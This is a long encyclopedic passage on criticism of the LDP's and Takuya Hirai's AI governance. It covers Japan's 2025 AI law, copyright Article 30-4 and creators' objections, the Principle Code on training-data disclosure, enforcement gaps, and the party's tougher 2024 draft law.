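# Criticisms of Takuya Hirai and the LDP's approach to AI governance

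## Hirai, the party's AI policy and the case for it

Takuya Hirai is a Japanese politician of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the country's main ruling party. He was president of Nishinippon Broadcasting, which he and his family own, before he entered the lower house of parliament in 2000. He became Japan's first digital minister in September 2021 and held the office for about five weeks, until the prime minister changed that October. He has influenced artificial intelligence (AI) policy mostly through the party, where he has led the Headquarters for the Promotion of a Digital Society (the digital headquarters), which issues the LDP's digital and AI proposals.

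The best known of these proposals are the AI white papers, which began in 2023. The government has followed their general approach by promoting the use of AI, issuing guidance with no penalties for ignoring it (soft law), and adding few binding rules (hard law) to those already in force. Creators, civil society groups, legal scholars and safety advocates have objected to the copyright rules, the absence of penalties in Japan's AI law, and the party's closeness to technology companies. Much of that criticism targets the law, the government or the party rather than Hirai by name.

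### Hirai and Taira

In May 2023 the party handed its first AI white paper to Fumio Kishida, then prime minister. According to the LDP's notice of the event, in a machine translation posted by nishio, Hirai headed the digital headquarters, which issued the paper. Masaaki Taira chaired its two project teams, one on AI and one on web3 (services built on blockchains), which had written the papers.

Taira has also been the more visible advocate of the policy. He later served as digital minister himself, and Gakusei Shinbun's *Masaaki Taira, Member of the House of Representatives* (2025) ran its interview with him under a call to become "the world's most AI-friendly country". By November 2026 he headed the party's cybersecurity headquarters, and he spoke in that role to Kuramae and Ito (2026) in *平将明･自民サイバー本部長に聞く（下）*. His remarks are his own and do not represent a joint position.

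Hirai now leads the party's new AI and Digital Society headquarters, which held its first meeting on 13 October 2026. The guest was Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and the subject was cyberattacks. According to Akinai (2026), in *自民党AI・デジタル社会推進本部が初会合*, Hirai opened by saying that attackers had very probably used AI in recent incidents. He added that people who routinely use AI have a different feel for it, and a different sense of danger, from people who do not. This view concerns awareness of risk and does not commit him to a position on penalties or copyright. The closest he has to a position on regulation is still the 2023 paper that his headquarters put forward.

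The proposals of spring 2026 are harder to attribute to an individual. The title page of the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) credits the AI and web3 Subcommittee, the successor to Taira's project team, but names no politician. The Digital Agency's notice of the handover, *Received a Proposal on “Digital Nippon 2026” from the Liberal Democratic Party* (2026), names Matsumoto, the minister who received the package, but nobody from the party. Neither document gives grounds for treating the 2026 text as Hirai's personal programme.

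### How a party paper becomes policy

A white paper of this kind has no legal force. It starts with hearings. The annex to White Paper 2.0 lists 26 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 at which ministries, companies and academics presented, though a few dealt with stablecoins and other payments matters. The subcommittee also has a working group of seven people from outside parliament, four of them attorneys. The party's Policy Research Council then approves the text, which makes it LDP policy. Taira announced in 2023 that the first papers had become party policy. The party then delivers the paper to the prime minister or a minister, who usually belongs to the same party and can tell officials to act on it.

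The first paper appeared in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. Its summary, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), calls for a new national strategy, a stronger domestic base for developing AI, and wider use of AI in government and business. The last chapter proposes a new approach to regulation. The project team mentioned two risks of language models, plausible falsehoods and sophisticated fake information, and wrote that it was time to reconsider how closely Japan should align with American and European rules.

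In December the digital headquarters issued an urgent proposal on AI safety, the LDP's *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023). It said the April paper had helped prompt Kishida's Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries agreed guidelines for AI developers, and the creation of the government's AI Strategy Council. The second white paper, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), called the first one the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI. The party was assessing its own work, and some of this would probably have happened anyway, because Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and every member government was reacting to ChatGPT.

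The project team issued its 2024 paper on 11 April with the subtitle "toward the world's most AI-friendly country". Critics have since given the slogan a lot of attention. The paper had two chapters, one on competitiveness (use, research and infrastructure) and one on safety (governance, disinformation and intellectual property).

A narrower proposal gives much better evidence of influence. On 19 December 2025 the subcommittee asked for a far stronger AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates AI safety. The LDP's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) called for AISI to become a body that developers around the world would commission to test their most advanced models before release. It also called for a first expansion from 30 staff to 60, with secondments from every ministry and salaries above the civil service scale. The Cabinet Office then drew up slides titled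 as a response to the subcommittee, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*. Officials set the party's demands beside an instruction from Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi to aim for about 200 people, the British level. The party's text therefore reached the government's working papers, though the prime minister's target was more than three times the party's first step.

### The 2025 law

On 28 May 2025 parliament passed a law to promote research, development and use of AI-related technology (Japan's AI law), and most of it took effect on 4 June. The official outline from the Prime Minister's Office, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*, gives the law's purpose as better lives for citizens and a stronger economy. The law created an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of all cabinet ministers and chaired by the prime minister, and requires a national AI Basic Plan. It also directs the government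 to write guidelines in line with international norms, study cases in which AI harms people's rights, and give businesses guidance and advice. Businesses must cooperate with the state's measures, but the law sets no penalty for those that refuse. A supplementary clause provides for later review. The headquarters first met on 12 September 2025. The internal affairs minister, Murakami, raised the problem of humans losing control of AI at that meeting, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *人工知能戦略本部（第１回）議事概要* (2025).

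The party claims much of the credit for this law too. According to White Paper 2.0, members of the working group drafted a "Responsible AI Promotion Basic Act" that became the law's foundation. The draft took up the 2024 white paper's idea that operators of AI that is particularly important as social infrastructure might have to report on their safety arrangements. The enacted law is softer than the party's draft on this point. Its official outline lists no such duty, and in 2026 the party was still asking the Cabinet Office to examine the idea.

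### The case for soft law

The argument begins with Japan's existing law. The Cabinet Office's outline of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, presented the new statute as an addition to the criminal code and to the laws for particular industries. Someone who clones a voice to swindle people still commits fraud. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act already covers AI training, permitting uses such as data analysis without the owner's consent, within limits. In White Paper 2.0, the subcommittee wanted ministries to publicise that imitating a performer's voice with generative AI may infringe the right of publicity, an existing right to control the commercial use of one's identity. Because these rules address the harm rather than the technique, parliament need not rewrite them for each new model.

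They also leave gaps. In the same white paper, the party's subcommittee acknowledged that effective means of handling problems outside existing law "are limited". Even on protecting voices, it asked ministries to keep discussing whether performers need new hard law.

A second argument for the party's approach is that AI changes quickly. In 2023 the project team was worried about chatbots that make things up. Three years later the subcommittee was writing about agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal without an instruction at each one. Detailed rules written in 2023 would have missed at least some of the new risks, and ministries can revise a guideline much faster than parliament can amend a statute. This is a good argument against detailed technical statutes but a weaker one against penalties, because a fine for ignoring a government request for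 information does not go out of date when the models change.

Another argument is that Japan is a latecomer, which the government stressed when it presented the bill. The Cabinet Office cited the following figures from surveys and estimates published in 2023 and 2024.

| | Japan | United States | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2023 | about $0.7bn | about $67.2bn | about $7.8bn | not given |
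| Individuals using generative AI | 9% | 46% | 56% | 35% |
| Companies using it in their work | 47% | 85% | 84% | 73% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 74% | 39% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 56% | 65% |

The gap is real, and a country with a hundredth of America's private investment has reason to worry about deterring the little it has. But the table does not show that regulation causes low use. Japan had no AI statute when the researchers collected these numbers, and Germans, who live under the European Union's stricter tradition of technology regulation, used generative AI almost four times as much. The EU's own AI Act had not yet begun to apply, so the comparison does not show that hard law is harmless either. The party itself often blames other things for low use. Japan ranks 54th of 55 countries for AI use in schools, which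 White Paper 2.0 attributes to poor training, a risk-averse culture, slow procurement and scattered data. The subcommittee does complain of legal friction in robotics, where companies hesitate to share factory data, but it blames privacy and trade-secret law, which a light AI statute leaves in place.

The last two rows of the table show that, of the four populations, the Japanese had the least faith in existing rules and the strongest wish for regulation. The government took this as a reason to pass a law, reasoning that anxious people do not adopt a technology. Someone who favours stricter rules can conclude from the same two numbers that a law without penalties would not reassure people.

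The fourth strand, which is demographic, is the most particular to Japan. In slides for a government council on digital reform, Matsumoto (2025), in *デジタル行財政改革の今後の取組方針について*, put the working-age population at about 74.2 million in 2022 and 55.4 million in 2050, a fall of a quarter. Over the same period the elderly share of the population rises from 29% to 37%. Fewer workers will have to care for more people, drive lorries and maintain bridges. The subcommittee concluded from this in White Paper 2.0 that Japan stands to gain more from automation than any other country, and therefore to lose more from delay. The opening chapters give no estimate to support this, though the direction of the claim is plausible. Adoption is lowest in the sectors where the need is said to be greatest. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026) gives generative AI use as 8.9% in medicine, care and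 welfare and 12.4% in logistics and transport. A defender of soft law can cite those figures as a reason to avoid creating obstacles, but they would be stronger evidence if anyone had shown that care homes and haulage firms hold back for fear of regulation.

### White Paper 2.0 and the move towards harder rules

The party has since changed its argument. The second chapter of the LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0*, whose final Japanese text is dated 19 May 2026, sets out what the subcommittee calls three paradigm shifts. One concerns "AI sovereignty", where the subcommittee argues that Japan should secure control and bargaining power across chips, computing, data and electricity, and should not assume that having a home-grown language model is enough. Another moves the focus from what AI can do to what only humans can do. The subcommittee accepts that the change will bring unemployment, unstable wages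 and wider regional gaps, and says the state must prepare retraining and a safety net.

The remaining shift concerns governance. The subcommittee wrote that the debate over more or less regulation had run its course, and proposed to "design trust" through rules, technical controls such as model testing and audits, and better understanding among users. In the fifth chapter of White Paper 2.0, it reversed the earlier argument about speed. It argued that because AI changes so fast, Japan can no longer wait for a serious accident before it starts to legislate, and that parliament should keep reviewing and updating hard law alongside the guidelines. It also asked the government to consider penalties for companies that in bad faith ignore requests under Article 16 of Japan's AI law, which covers investigations and advice. MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting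 innovation* (2026) described the policy as a mixture of soft and hard law. Critics and defenders who treat the LDP as a party of pure soft law are describing its earlier position.

The government has adopted some of the party's ideas. In July its draft of a second Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office's *第Ⅱ期人工知能基本計画（案）（概要）*, used the party's phrases "AI sovereignty" and "responsible agile governance", which is the subcommittee's name for rules under constant revision. On 10 July Takaichi promised to review Japan's AI law and related rules so that the state could evaluate high-performance AI, in remarks her office published as *人工知能戦略本部* (2026). On 22 October the chief cabinet secretary, Kihara, told the responsible minister to proceed with that review. His remarks, in the Prime Minister's Office's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026), set a year-end deadline for a plan to speed up the use of AI and left work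 on strengthening AI governance until after the new year.

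## Creators' objections to the use of their work without permission

Developers train generative AI on pictures, articles and recordings collected from the internet, and Article 30-4 lets them do much of this without asking the owners. Parliament passed the article in 2018, five years before the LDP's first AI white paper. But the party relies on it, and none of the party's 2026 proposals for creators would change it.

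### How Article 30-4 works

Copying a picture normally requires the owner's permission. Article 30-4 lets people use a work without permission if their purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or to let others enjoy them. Using software to extract statistical patterns from a billion drawings, unlike looking at a drawing for pleasure, is not enjoyment in this sense, and the article lists data analysis as an example of a permitted use. The use must also be limited to what the purpose requires and must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Komeito, then the LDP's coalition partner, summarised the article similarly in its October 2024 answer to the Japan Actors Union.

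This wording is open to more than one reading. In March 2024 a subcommittee advising the Agency for Cultural Affairs published an interpretation of it, which does not bind the courts. To see the interpretation's effect, suppose an illustrator has put 300 drawings on her website.

Under Japanese copyright law, a company that scrapes several billion images to train a general image model needs no permission from an artist whose work is among them, and owes her nothing, because its purpose is analysis. A notice on her site forbidding AI training does not by itself change this. There is a narrow exception for unreasonable harm, and the standard example is a developer copying a database sold for data analysis instead of buying it. If the artist had blocked crawlers and was preparing to sell her drawings as such a database, a developer who got round the block might need her permission. The fear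 of losing commissions to cheap pictures in her style is not enough for the exception to apply, because copyright does not protect style.

A user might train the finished model further on only one illustrator's 300 drawings. If he wants pictures that reproduce her original expression, he intends people to enjoy that expression, and Article 30-4 no longer covers his copying. If he wants only her general style, it may still cover him. The line is hard to draw in practice because 300 drawings by one person can share more than a style, such as a recurring character, and training aimed at reproducing that shared expression requires permission.

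If someone uses an AI system to generate a picture that looks like an artist's drawing, a court would ask whether the two are similar in their creative expression and whether the picture derives from the drawing. Under the Agency for Cultural Affairs' interpretation, the court would normally presume that the picture derived from her drawing if the drawing was in the training data, even if the user had never seen her work. She therefore needs to know what was in the training data, but the company that has this information has no general duty to tell her.

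### What creators have asked for

In August 2023 the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association issued a joint statement with book publishers, magazine publishers and photographers. They argued that nobody had properly considered the harms of generative AI when parliament passed Article 30-4, and that its exception for unreasonable harm was not clear enough.

Performers have a further problem, because copyright law does not cover the sound of a person's voice. In October 2024 the Japan Actors Union asked political parties what they thought of AI voices, video and images made without consent, whether the Copyright Act needed amending, and whether infringement by generative AI called for new legislation. Komeito replied that copyright owners could already take legal action over infringing material and that anything further needed discussion. It also said it would consider countermeasures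 with reference to the EU rule that lets owners opt out of commercial AI training. The LDP's 2026 proposals for creators contain no such opt-out. In November 2024 the union and two other industry bodies asked producers to get performers' consent, to label AI voices, and to keep them out of anime and dubbing.

The manga and anime industries made the broadest demand. On 31 October 2025, the Japan Cartoonists Association, the Association of Japanese Animations and a group of large publishers issued a joint statement calling on AI companies to ask permission before both training and generating, disclose what they had trained on, and pay the owners who agreed. Permission would change the most, because only a right to refuse lets owners set a price before their work is used, while disclosure helps them find out what happened afterward.

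### Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0

The joint statement followed a month of argument about Sora 2, the video generator OpenAI released on 30 September 2025. Users were soon posting clips of well-known Japanese characters. Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister responsible for intellectual property, said on 10 October that the government had asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright. Taira, then digital minister, wanted the company to seek owners' consent first instead of waiting for them to object.

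On 27 October the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), an anti-piracy body for Japanese studios and publishers, wrote to OpenAI asking it to stop training on CODA members' works without permission and to respond properly to their complaints. CODA argued that where a model's outputs closely resemble particular works, copying those works for training may infringe copyright. The agency's interpretation gives this some support, because a developer whose model very often produces near-copies may have intended it to do so, and if so, Article 30-4 would not cover the training.

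The pattern repeated in February 2026 with Seedance 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance. Clips of characters such as Ultraman spread, the government began to look into the matter, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. In White Paper 2.0, the LDP's subcommittee mentioned a similar case involving an unnamed foreign video generator and wrote that requests from the government or the party had brought "a certain degree of responsive improvement" from foreign companies. This claim is fair but limited. Companies can filter famous characters out of their outputs without retraining their models, and ministers will intervene over a character like Ultraman, but neither does much for illustrators.

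### The party's reply

The subcommittee responded to creators in the fourth chapter of White Paper 2.0. It accepted that rights owners are increasingly worried and that individual Japanese businesses have rarely enforced their rights in court. It also described generative AI as indispensable to understaffed studios. Its main argument was that enforcement and licensing complement each other, because owners who can enforce their rights can sell licences. The subcommittee wrote, without giving figures, that both industries in Japan will hollow out if owners and AI companies remain in conflict.

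Four proposals followed:

- The Cabinet Office should press services that often produce infringing outputs to prevent them and to explain what they trained on, and should then use its powers of guidance and advice under Japan's AI law.
- Ministries should support licensing with model contracts, shared data systems and tests of how to divide the payments.
- They should find out what stops individual owners from exercising their rights, and make enforcement more effective.
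- They should publicise the existing protection for performers' voices and keep discussing whether it needs new hard law.

The first proposal is the most concrete and covers both training data and outputs. Its force depends on the AI law, and *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the government intends to add penalties to that law. In the third proposal, the subcommittee concedes much of the creators' case about enforcement. But it did not take up the demand for permission before training, and its licensing proposal helps only "rights holders who are positively disposed to licensing", not those who want to refuse. The subcommittee's proposals do not show Hirai's own view of Article 30-4.

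### The Principle Code

The government responded to the demand for disclosure with the Principle Code, which applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public in Japan, including foreign ones. Under its "comply or explain" approach, a company that accepts the code either follows each principle or publishes its reasons for not doing so. The code has no legal force, and the Cabinet Office does not check what companies file.

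Under Principle 1, a company publishes an outline of its models, the kinds of data it trained them on, its crawlers and its measures to protect intellectual property. Those measures include respecting paywalls, avoiding pirate sites and providing a contact point for rights owners. Under Principle 2, owners who have begun or are preparing legal proceedings can submit a web address and ask whether the company's data included it. Principle 3 gives a similar right to users who notice that something they generated resembles an existing work.

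A footnote in the Cabinet Office's draft of 18 August 2026 explains that an owner is not meant to use Principle 2 to ask whether a particular work was in the data. The illustrator would instead submit the address of the page showing her drawing, and the company would tell her whether it or one of its data suppliers had crawled that domain. A yes would still help her show that the model had access to her work. Users who ask under Principle 3 must promise not to use the answer in any lawsuit.

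The code has changed considerably since the government published a first draft on 26 December 2025. The consultation received 2,161 comments, 99 of them from organisations. According to the Cabinet Office's April 2026 summary, some respondents wanted binding rules and others wanted legislation if enough companies ignored the code. The government's panel on intellectual property and AI held two hearings that month. Newspapers and CODA submitted papers to the first. Publishers, broadcasters, record companies, software and electronics associations, and AI companies submitted papers to the second.

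Business groups objected strongly to the code. In comments filed in January 2026, the Japan Association of New Economy, a federation of internet and technology companies, argued that a list of crawled addresses is a trade secret, that start-ups could not afford to handle requests, and that companies building on another firm's model cannot know its training data. It also doubted that the code would be voluntary in practice, since investors increasingly judge companies on AI governance and might see explaining non-compliance as a sign of bad faith. It said the burden contradicted the government's aim of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. Furukawa (2026), a lawyer at the AI company ABEJA who spoke for eleven firms, said that the EU's AI Act has no equivalent of Principles 2 and 3.

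The point about other firms' models is valid, and the August draft largely addresses it for individual requests, because a company that cannot answer only has to name the model's developer. The worry about trade secrets is harder to judge. A complete list of sources could be valuable to a competitor, but under Principle 2 an owner learns about only one domain at a time.

Officials described the revisions to the panel on 18 August, according to the minutes of the AI時代の知的財産権検討会 (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, an English version of the December draft, had named the EU AI Act as one of the code's models. Officials dropped the reference to avoid misunderstanding, because the code is only soft law. They exempted subcontractors, pure research, systems that run only on a client's own data, and some industry-specific systems that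 are very unlikely to produce infringing material. They also clarified that the code does not force companies to reveal trade secrets or sensitive security information, and that a company has "explained" itself if it gives grounds showing that an answer is technically impossible. Officials deleted a planned exception for open-source software, which the Japan Association of New Economy had supported but many companies and owners had questioned.

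The Business Software Alliance welcomed the revised code. The Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, called it gutted, and *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) reported that it drew public scepticism because it is not binding. "Gutted" overstates the change, since the revision kept all three principles, but it did give companies several new grounds for declining to answer.

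The government adopted the code on 25 August (Jiji Press, *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*, 2026) and began accepting filings on 26 October. Akinai's *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社* (2026) compares three of the five companies that filed on the first day. SB Intuitions, which develops the Sarashina models, agreed to answer owners and users within reasonable limits. ABEJA declined, saying that it does not hold the addresses from which its training data came. Google also declined, saying that a model does not store its training data or the data's addresses, that there is no reliable way to tell outsiders whether a given address was used, and that disclosure could expose trade secrets or security information.

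Google's first reason is irrelevant because the code concerns the training data, and a company can keep records of that data whatever the model stores. The code allows reasons like the other two, and no official will check them. OpenAI and ByteDance, whose video generators had caused the disputes, were not among the five, though others may have filed since.

### Training, outputs and the chances of a remedy

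Legal scholars who defend Article 30-4 mostly argue that the harm comes from a model's outputs. Tatsuhiro Ueno of Waseda University set out the theory in a 2021 article in *GRUR International*. Under this theory, copyright protects the owner's chance to earn money from people who want to enjoy a work, and analysing the work by computer does not satisfy any of that demand. If a model produces a copy, the owner has an ordinary copyright claim over it.

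Article 30-4's exception for uses that don't involve enjoying a work fits a search index better than an image generator, because the generator's developer analyses drawings to make pictures that people will enjoy instead. How much this matters depends on the copyright owner. A studio can do a lot with claims over outputs, because an unlicensed image of Ultraman infringes copyright regardless of the law on training. An illustrator who loses commissions to pictures in her style has no claim over them, because none of them copies a drawing of hers. Only a rule on training, or a payment scheme outside copyright, would help her. The main disagreement is over whether the law should protect her from that kind of competition, which Article 30-4 does not do.

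In August, two copyright scholars on the panel, Ueno and Yoshiyuki Tamura, also questioned why the code exempts low-risk systems only if they specialise in one industry. Tamura wanted to exempt any system whose outputs do not reproduce creative expression, such as AI for controlling robots. Officials kept the limit because they feared companies would exploit a wider exemption. The scholars' questions make most sense if the danger lies in a system's outputs rather than in what its developer copied.

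Suing is difficult even when an output infringes. Japanese courts can order a party to produce documents, and litigants can ask each other questions, but the system has nothing as broad as American discovery. The Japan Association of New Economy wanted to leave disclosure to these procedures, in which a judge can protect secrets. But it predicted that few owners would use Principles 2 and 3, because they must first spot a resemblance and prepare to sue. Atsushi Okada, another member of the panel, questioned how fully a company facing a dispute would answer voluntarily. An official replied that the government would have to consider legislation if experience showed a need. Google's filing two months later gave Okada's doubt some support.

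Some large copyright owners have gone to court, including the Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi newspapers, which sued the American AI search company Perplexity in August 2025. Their cases concern a service that copies articles to answer users' questions, so they may not settle much about training. A freelance illustrator who sued could easily win less in damages than she pays her lawyer. The government's intellectual property plan of June 2026 includes work on stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement, according to Sekiguchi (2026), in *Japan’s 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy*. Collective enforcement would probably help a freelance illustrator more than Principle 2 would.

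Changing Article 30-4 would also achieve less than many of its critics hope. Courts generally judge copying under the law of the country where it takes place, and OpenAI and ByteDance do not have to train their models in Japan. A stricter rule would mainly affect developers who train in Japan, which is a serious argument for the party's position.

The weakness of licensing is that a developer who may train for free will pay only for extras, such as unpublished archives, well-labelled files or the right to generate a famous character. Studios and newspapers have these to sell, but the illustrator's 300 drawings are already online, so a developer doesn't need to pay for them. The subcommittee cited licensing deals abroad to support its case, and noted that they had come alongside frequent lawsuits. In the United States, at least, developers have had a reason to pay because a court might find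 their training unlawful. Article 30-4 removes most of that risk in Japan.

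## Whether Japan's AI law can be enforced

The LDP's proposals for creators depend partly on the Cabinet Office using its powers under Japan's AI law. Those powers are weak, and by November 2026 the government had accepted that it needed stronger ones. The criticism mostly concerns the law and the officials who designed it, not Hirai.

### What Article 16 allows

The official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), shows that the government can demand little. Article 16 directs the government to collect information on AI, analyse cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. The government is then to give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". The article does not mention inspections, orders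 or the compulsory production of documents.

Under Article 7, any business that develops, provides or uses AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures. This is firmer than the wording for research institutes and citizens, who only have to "endeavor" to cooperate, but the law sets no penalty for businesses that refuse. One Asia Lawyers (2026), in its client newsletter *日本の AI 法制*, described Article 7 as effectively the only one of the law's 28 articles addressed to companies.

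Article 16 of Japan's AI law gives the government nothing stronger than publicity to use against a company that doesn't cooperate. Suppose a company with no office in Japan runs an image generator, and its users turn photographs of Japanese women into sexual images. If the company doesn't reply when the Cabinet Office asks about its safeguards and complaint handling, it has failed to cooperate as Article 7 requires. Officials can then write again, advise it to install filters, and warn the public. They can also publish the company's name, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers. Publicity might worry a firm that sells software to Japanese banks, but it would matter much less to one whose customers came for the sexual images.

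Other laws could still apply. The Cabinet Office's interim report of 4 February 2025, in which two government panels set out the design of the AI law, lists the laws that cover deepfakes, including the criminal law on defamation, threats and obscene material, the child pornography law, the civil law on personality rights, and a law on how online platforms handle posts that infringe people's rights. The panels cited a case under defamation and copyright law in which someone had put celebrities' faces on performers in sexual videos.

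Most of these laws target whoever makes or posts the image. A victim could try to sue the toolmaker, but she would have to show that the company itself had wronged her, and then collect the money abroad. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), Cabinet Office officials told a government working group in November 2026 that criminal and industry laws deal with much of what AI users do wrong, but that no such law covers the companies that provide AI as a service.

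### Nobody can be compelled

Critics say the law does not let the government force anyone to answer its questions. A separate complaint, which needs a different remedy, is that developers of the most capable models have no duty to test them, report on them or disclose anything about them.

The best evidence for the first complaint comes from the government. In an outline of its conclusions issued on 18 November 2026, the working group reviewing the law for the Cabinet Office reported that some operators had not cooperated with a government investigation under Article 16. Nihon Jiji Shimbun noted that the outline does not identify the operators or the investigation. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Japan AI Regulation 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, dates the law's first use to January 2026, against sexual deepfakes. That is thin evidence, and nothing connects that use to the refusals.

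Before these refusals, the 2025 panels had predicted in the interim report that a law without penalties could still have some real effect on Japanese and foreign companies simply by stating their responsibilities. The prediction was reasonable and may have held for most companies, but it failed for at least a few, and companies with something to hide are the most likely to refuse.

The working group has seven members, including its chair, George Shishido of the University of Tokyo, the chief executive of ABEJA, and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. At its first meeting, on 28 October, members said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some places and not in others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. One comment was that the article presupposes that an infringement has already happened, so it is unclear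 whether officials can ask for a report when there is only a risk of infringement. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that the minutes do not attribute remarks to individuals.

On 29 June 2026, seven members of the government's Regulatory Reform Council, including Takafumi Ochiai, Makiko Nakamuro and Kentaro Kawabe, made a broader case for enforcement in a joint opinion, *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (2026). They wanted to modernise regulation for AI instead of simply loosening it, with new or stricter rules where the risk called for them. They also wanted stronger enforcement so that companies compete on equal terms. A company that ignores the Cabinet Office's questions has an advantage over one that spends time and money answering them.

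### No duty to test, report or disclose

A fine for ignoring Article 16 requests would not address the second complaint, because officials would still have to know what to ask. If a developer's own tests show that its new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the developer can release the model in Japan without telling anyone. It would not be fined, because nobody had asked it for anything.

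White Paper 2.0, from the LDP's subcommittee, mentions the case of Anthropic's model Mythos. In April 2026 it emerged that Mythos could discover large numbers of unknown vulnerabilities by itself, and Anthropic held back its general release. Japan's AI law did not require the company to test the model or to hold it back. If another developer had found the same ability in its own model and released it anyway, the Cabinet Office could have offered that developer advice.

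Safety advocates worry most about harms of this scale and about people losing control of AI. A table in the government's own interim report lists possible harms from AI and the main laws that deal with each. The entry for humans losing control of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the full range of human tasks) is "none". A member of the 2026 working group said that industry-specific laws apply close to the point of use and leave the development and testing of models unregulated.

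The party had heard these concerns early. On 7 March 2024, its AI project team met Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the best-known scientists warning about advanced AI. The next month, the team wrote in its 2024 white paper that experts around the world were already warning of a destructive loss of control.

One developer, Anthropic, has also asked for binding rules. Its Japanese arm told the working group on 11 November 2026 that voluntary efforts by AI companies were "insufficient". According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the company supported government oversight limited to developers of the most advanced models, with compulsory reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. Anthropic already does some of this work and would gain if its competitors had to do it too, but its position still counts against the view that such regulation would necessarily drive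 developers away.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the 2025 law can point out that existing criminal law already covers crimes committed with AI. The panels cited two cases under the ordinary criminal code, in which people had used generative AI to write a computer virus and to invent a woman for a romance fraud. This is a good answer to the claim that no law applies to AI in Japan, but it concerns users and does not address the entry marked "none".

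They also argue that Japanese companies follow guidance. In the interim report, the panels gave this as a reason for restraint. They said Japanese companies care so much about compliance that a new regulation might make them hold back from research and services that it allows. One Asia Lawyers gives some support to the claim that companies follow guidance. The firm warned clients not to assume that they can do nothing because there is no hard law, since government guidelines fill in what the statute leaves out.

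The argument is about Japanese companies, but the panels themselves observed that foreign companies provide much of the generative AI used in Japan. They wanted the law to cover foreign companies and suggested approaching them through their Japanese branches. This would give officials someone in Japan to contact, but a branch can decline to answer, just as a head office can.

The defenders' best argument is that early rules may be wrong. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. A 2023 American executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶, but the new administration revoked the order two weeks before the Japanese panels reported. The panels noted that some highly capable models no longer needed to be very large, so a fixed threshold could miss them. A member of the 2026 working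 group agreed that regulators would need to measure abilities as well as computation.

This is a strong objection to writing a fixed number into a statute, but a much weaker one to a duty to report serious accidents, which parliament can impose without predicting how developers will build the next model. Google took a middle position in its comments to the working group, opposing duties that apply before a model's release and asking that any incident reporting be limited to cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan.

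### The party's 2024 draft

A year before the government introduced its bill, the LDP had an outline of a much tougher law, the "Responsible AI Promotion Basic Act". Volunteers from the project team's working group presented it on 16 February 2024. They were Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, and the lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, with two colleagues.

The 2024 white paper reproduces their draft in an annex. Under the draft, the state would first designate developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) above a certain scale or with certain purposes. A designated developer would have to test its AI for high-risk uses, internally or with outsiders, and share information about risks with the government and other companies. It would also have to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against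 theft, and publish what its AI could and could not do. These duties resemble the voluntary commitments that leading American companies made in July 2023, but would have been compulsory.

The developer would then report regularly to the government or to a third party such as AISI. Officials would review the reports, publish their assessment and demand corrections. After an incident or a breach, they could require further reports and inspect the developer's premises. Companies that failed to meet their duties or disobeyed orders would face financial surcharges and criminal penalties.

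The drafters left hard questions open, including how to measure scale and whether to limit the law to models used in services offered in Japan. The project team still endorsed the approach. In the white paper, it kept guidelines as the basis of Japanese policy but asked the government to create a minimum legal framework for models with extremely large risks.

In May 2024 the government still seemed to be considering something similar. Its AI Strategy Team's paper *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024) had a section on developers of high-impact, high-risk AI. The duties were dropped during the work of the panels that reported in February 2025. The panels' reasons were general. They wanted to legislate only where companies' voluntary efforts could not be expected to work, to spare start-ups rules they could not manage, and to study how companies were developing and using AI before regulating them. But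 they allowed for new rules if risks appeared that existing arrangements could not handle.

Three of the draft's authors were close to that decision. Ikegai and Tonomura belonged to one of the panels and Okada to the other, so the government knew of their ideas when it dropped them. It is not clear from the report what each of them argued. White Paper 2.0 describes the draft as the foundation of Japan's AI law, which is hard to accept as far as enforcement is concerned. The enacted law shares the draft's aim of promoting AI while limiting its risks, but it has no provisions for designation, testing, regular reporting, inspections or penalties.

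### From the party's request to the July plan

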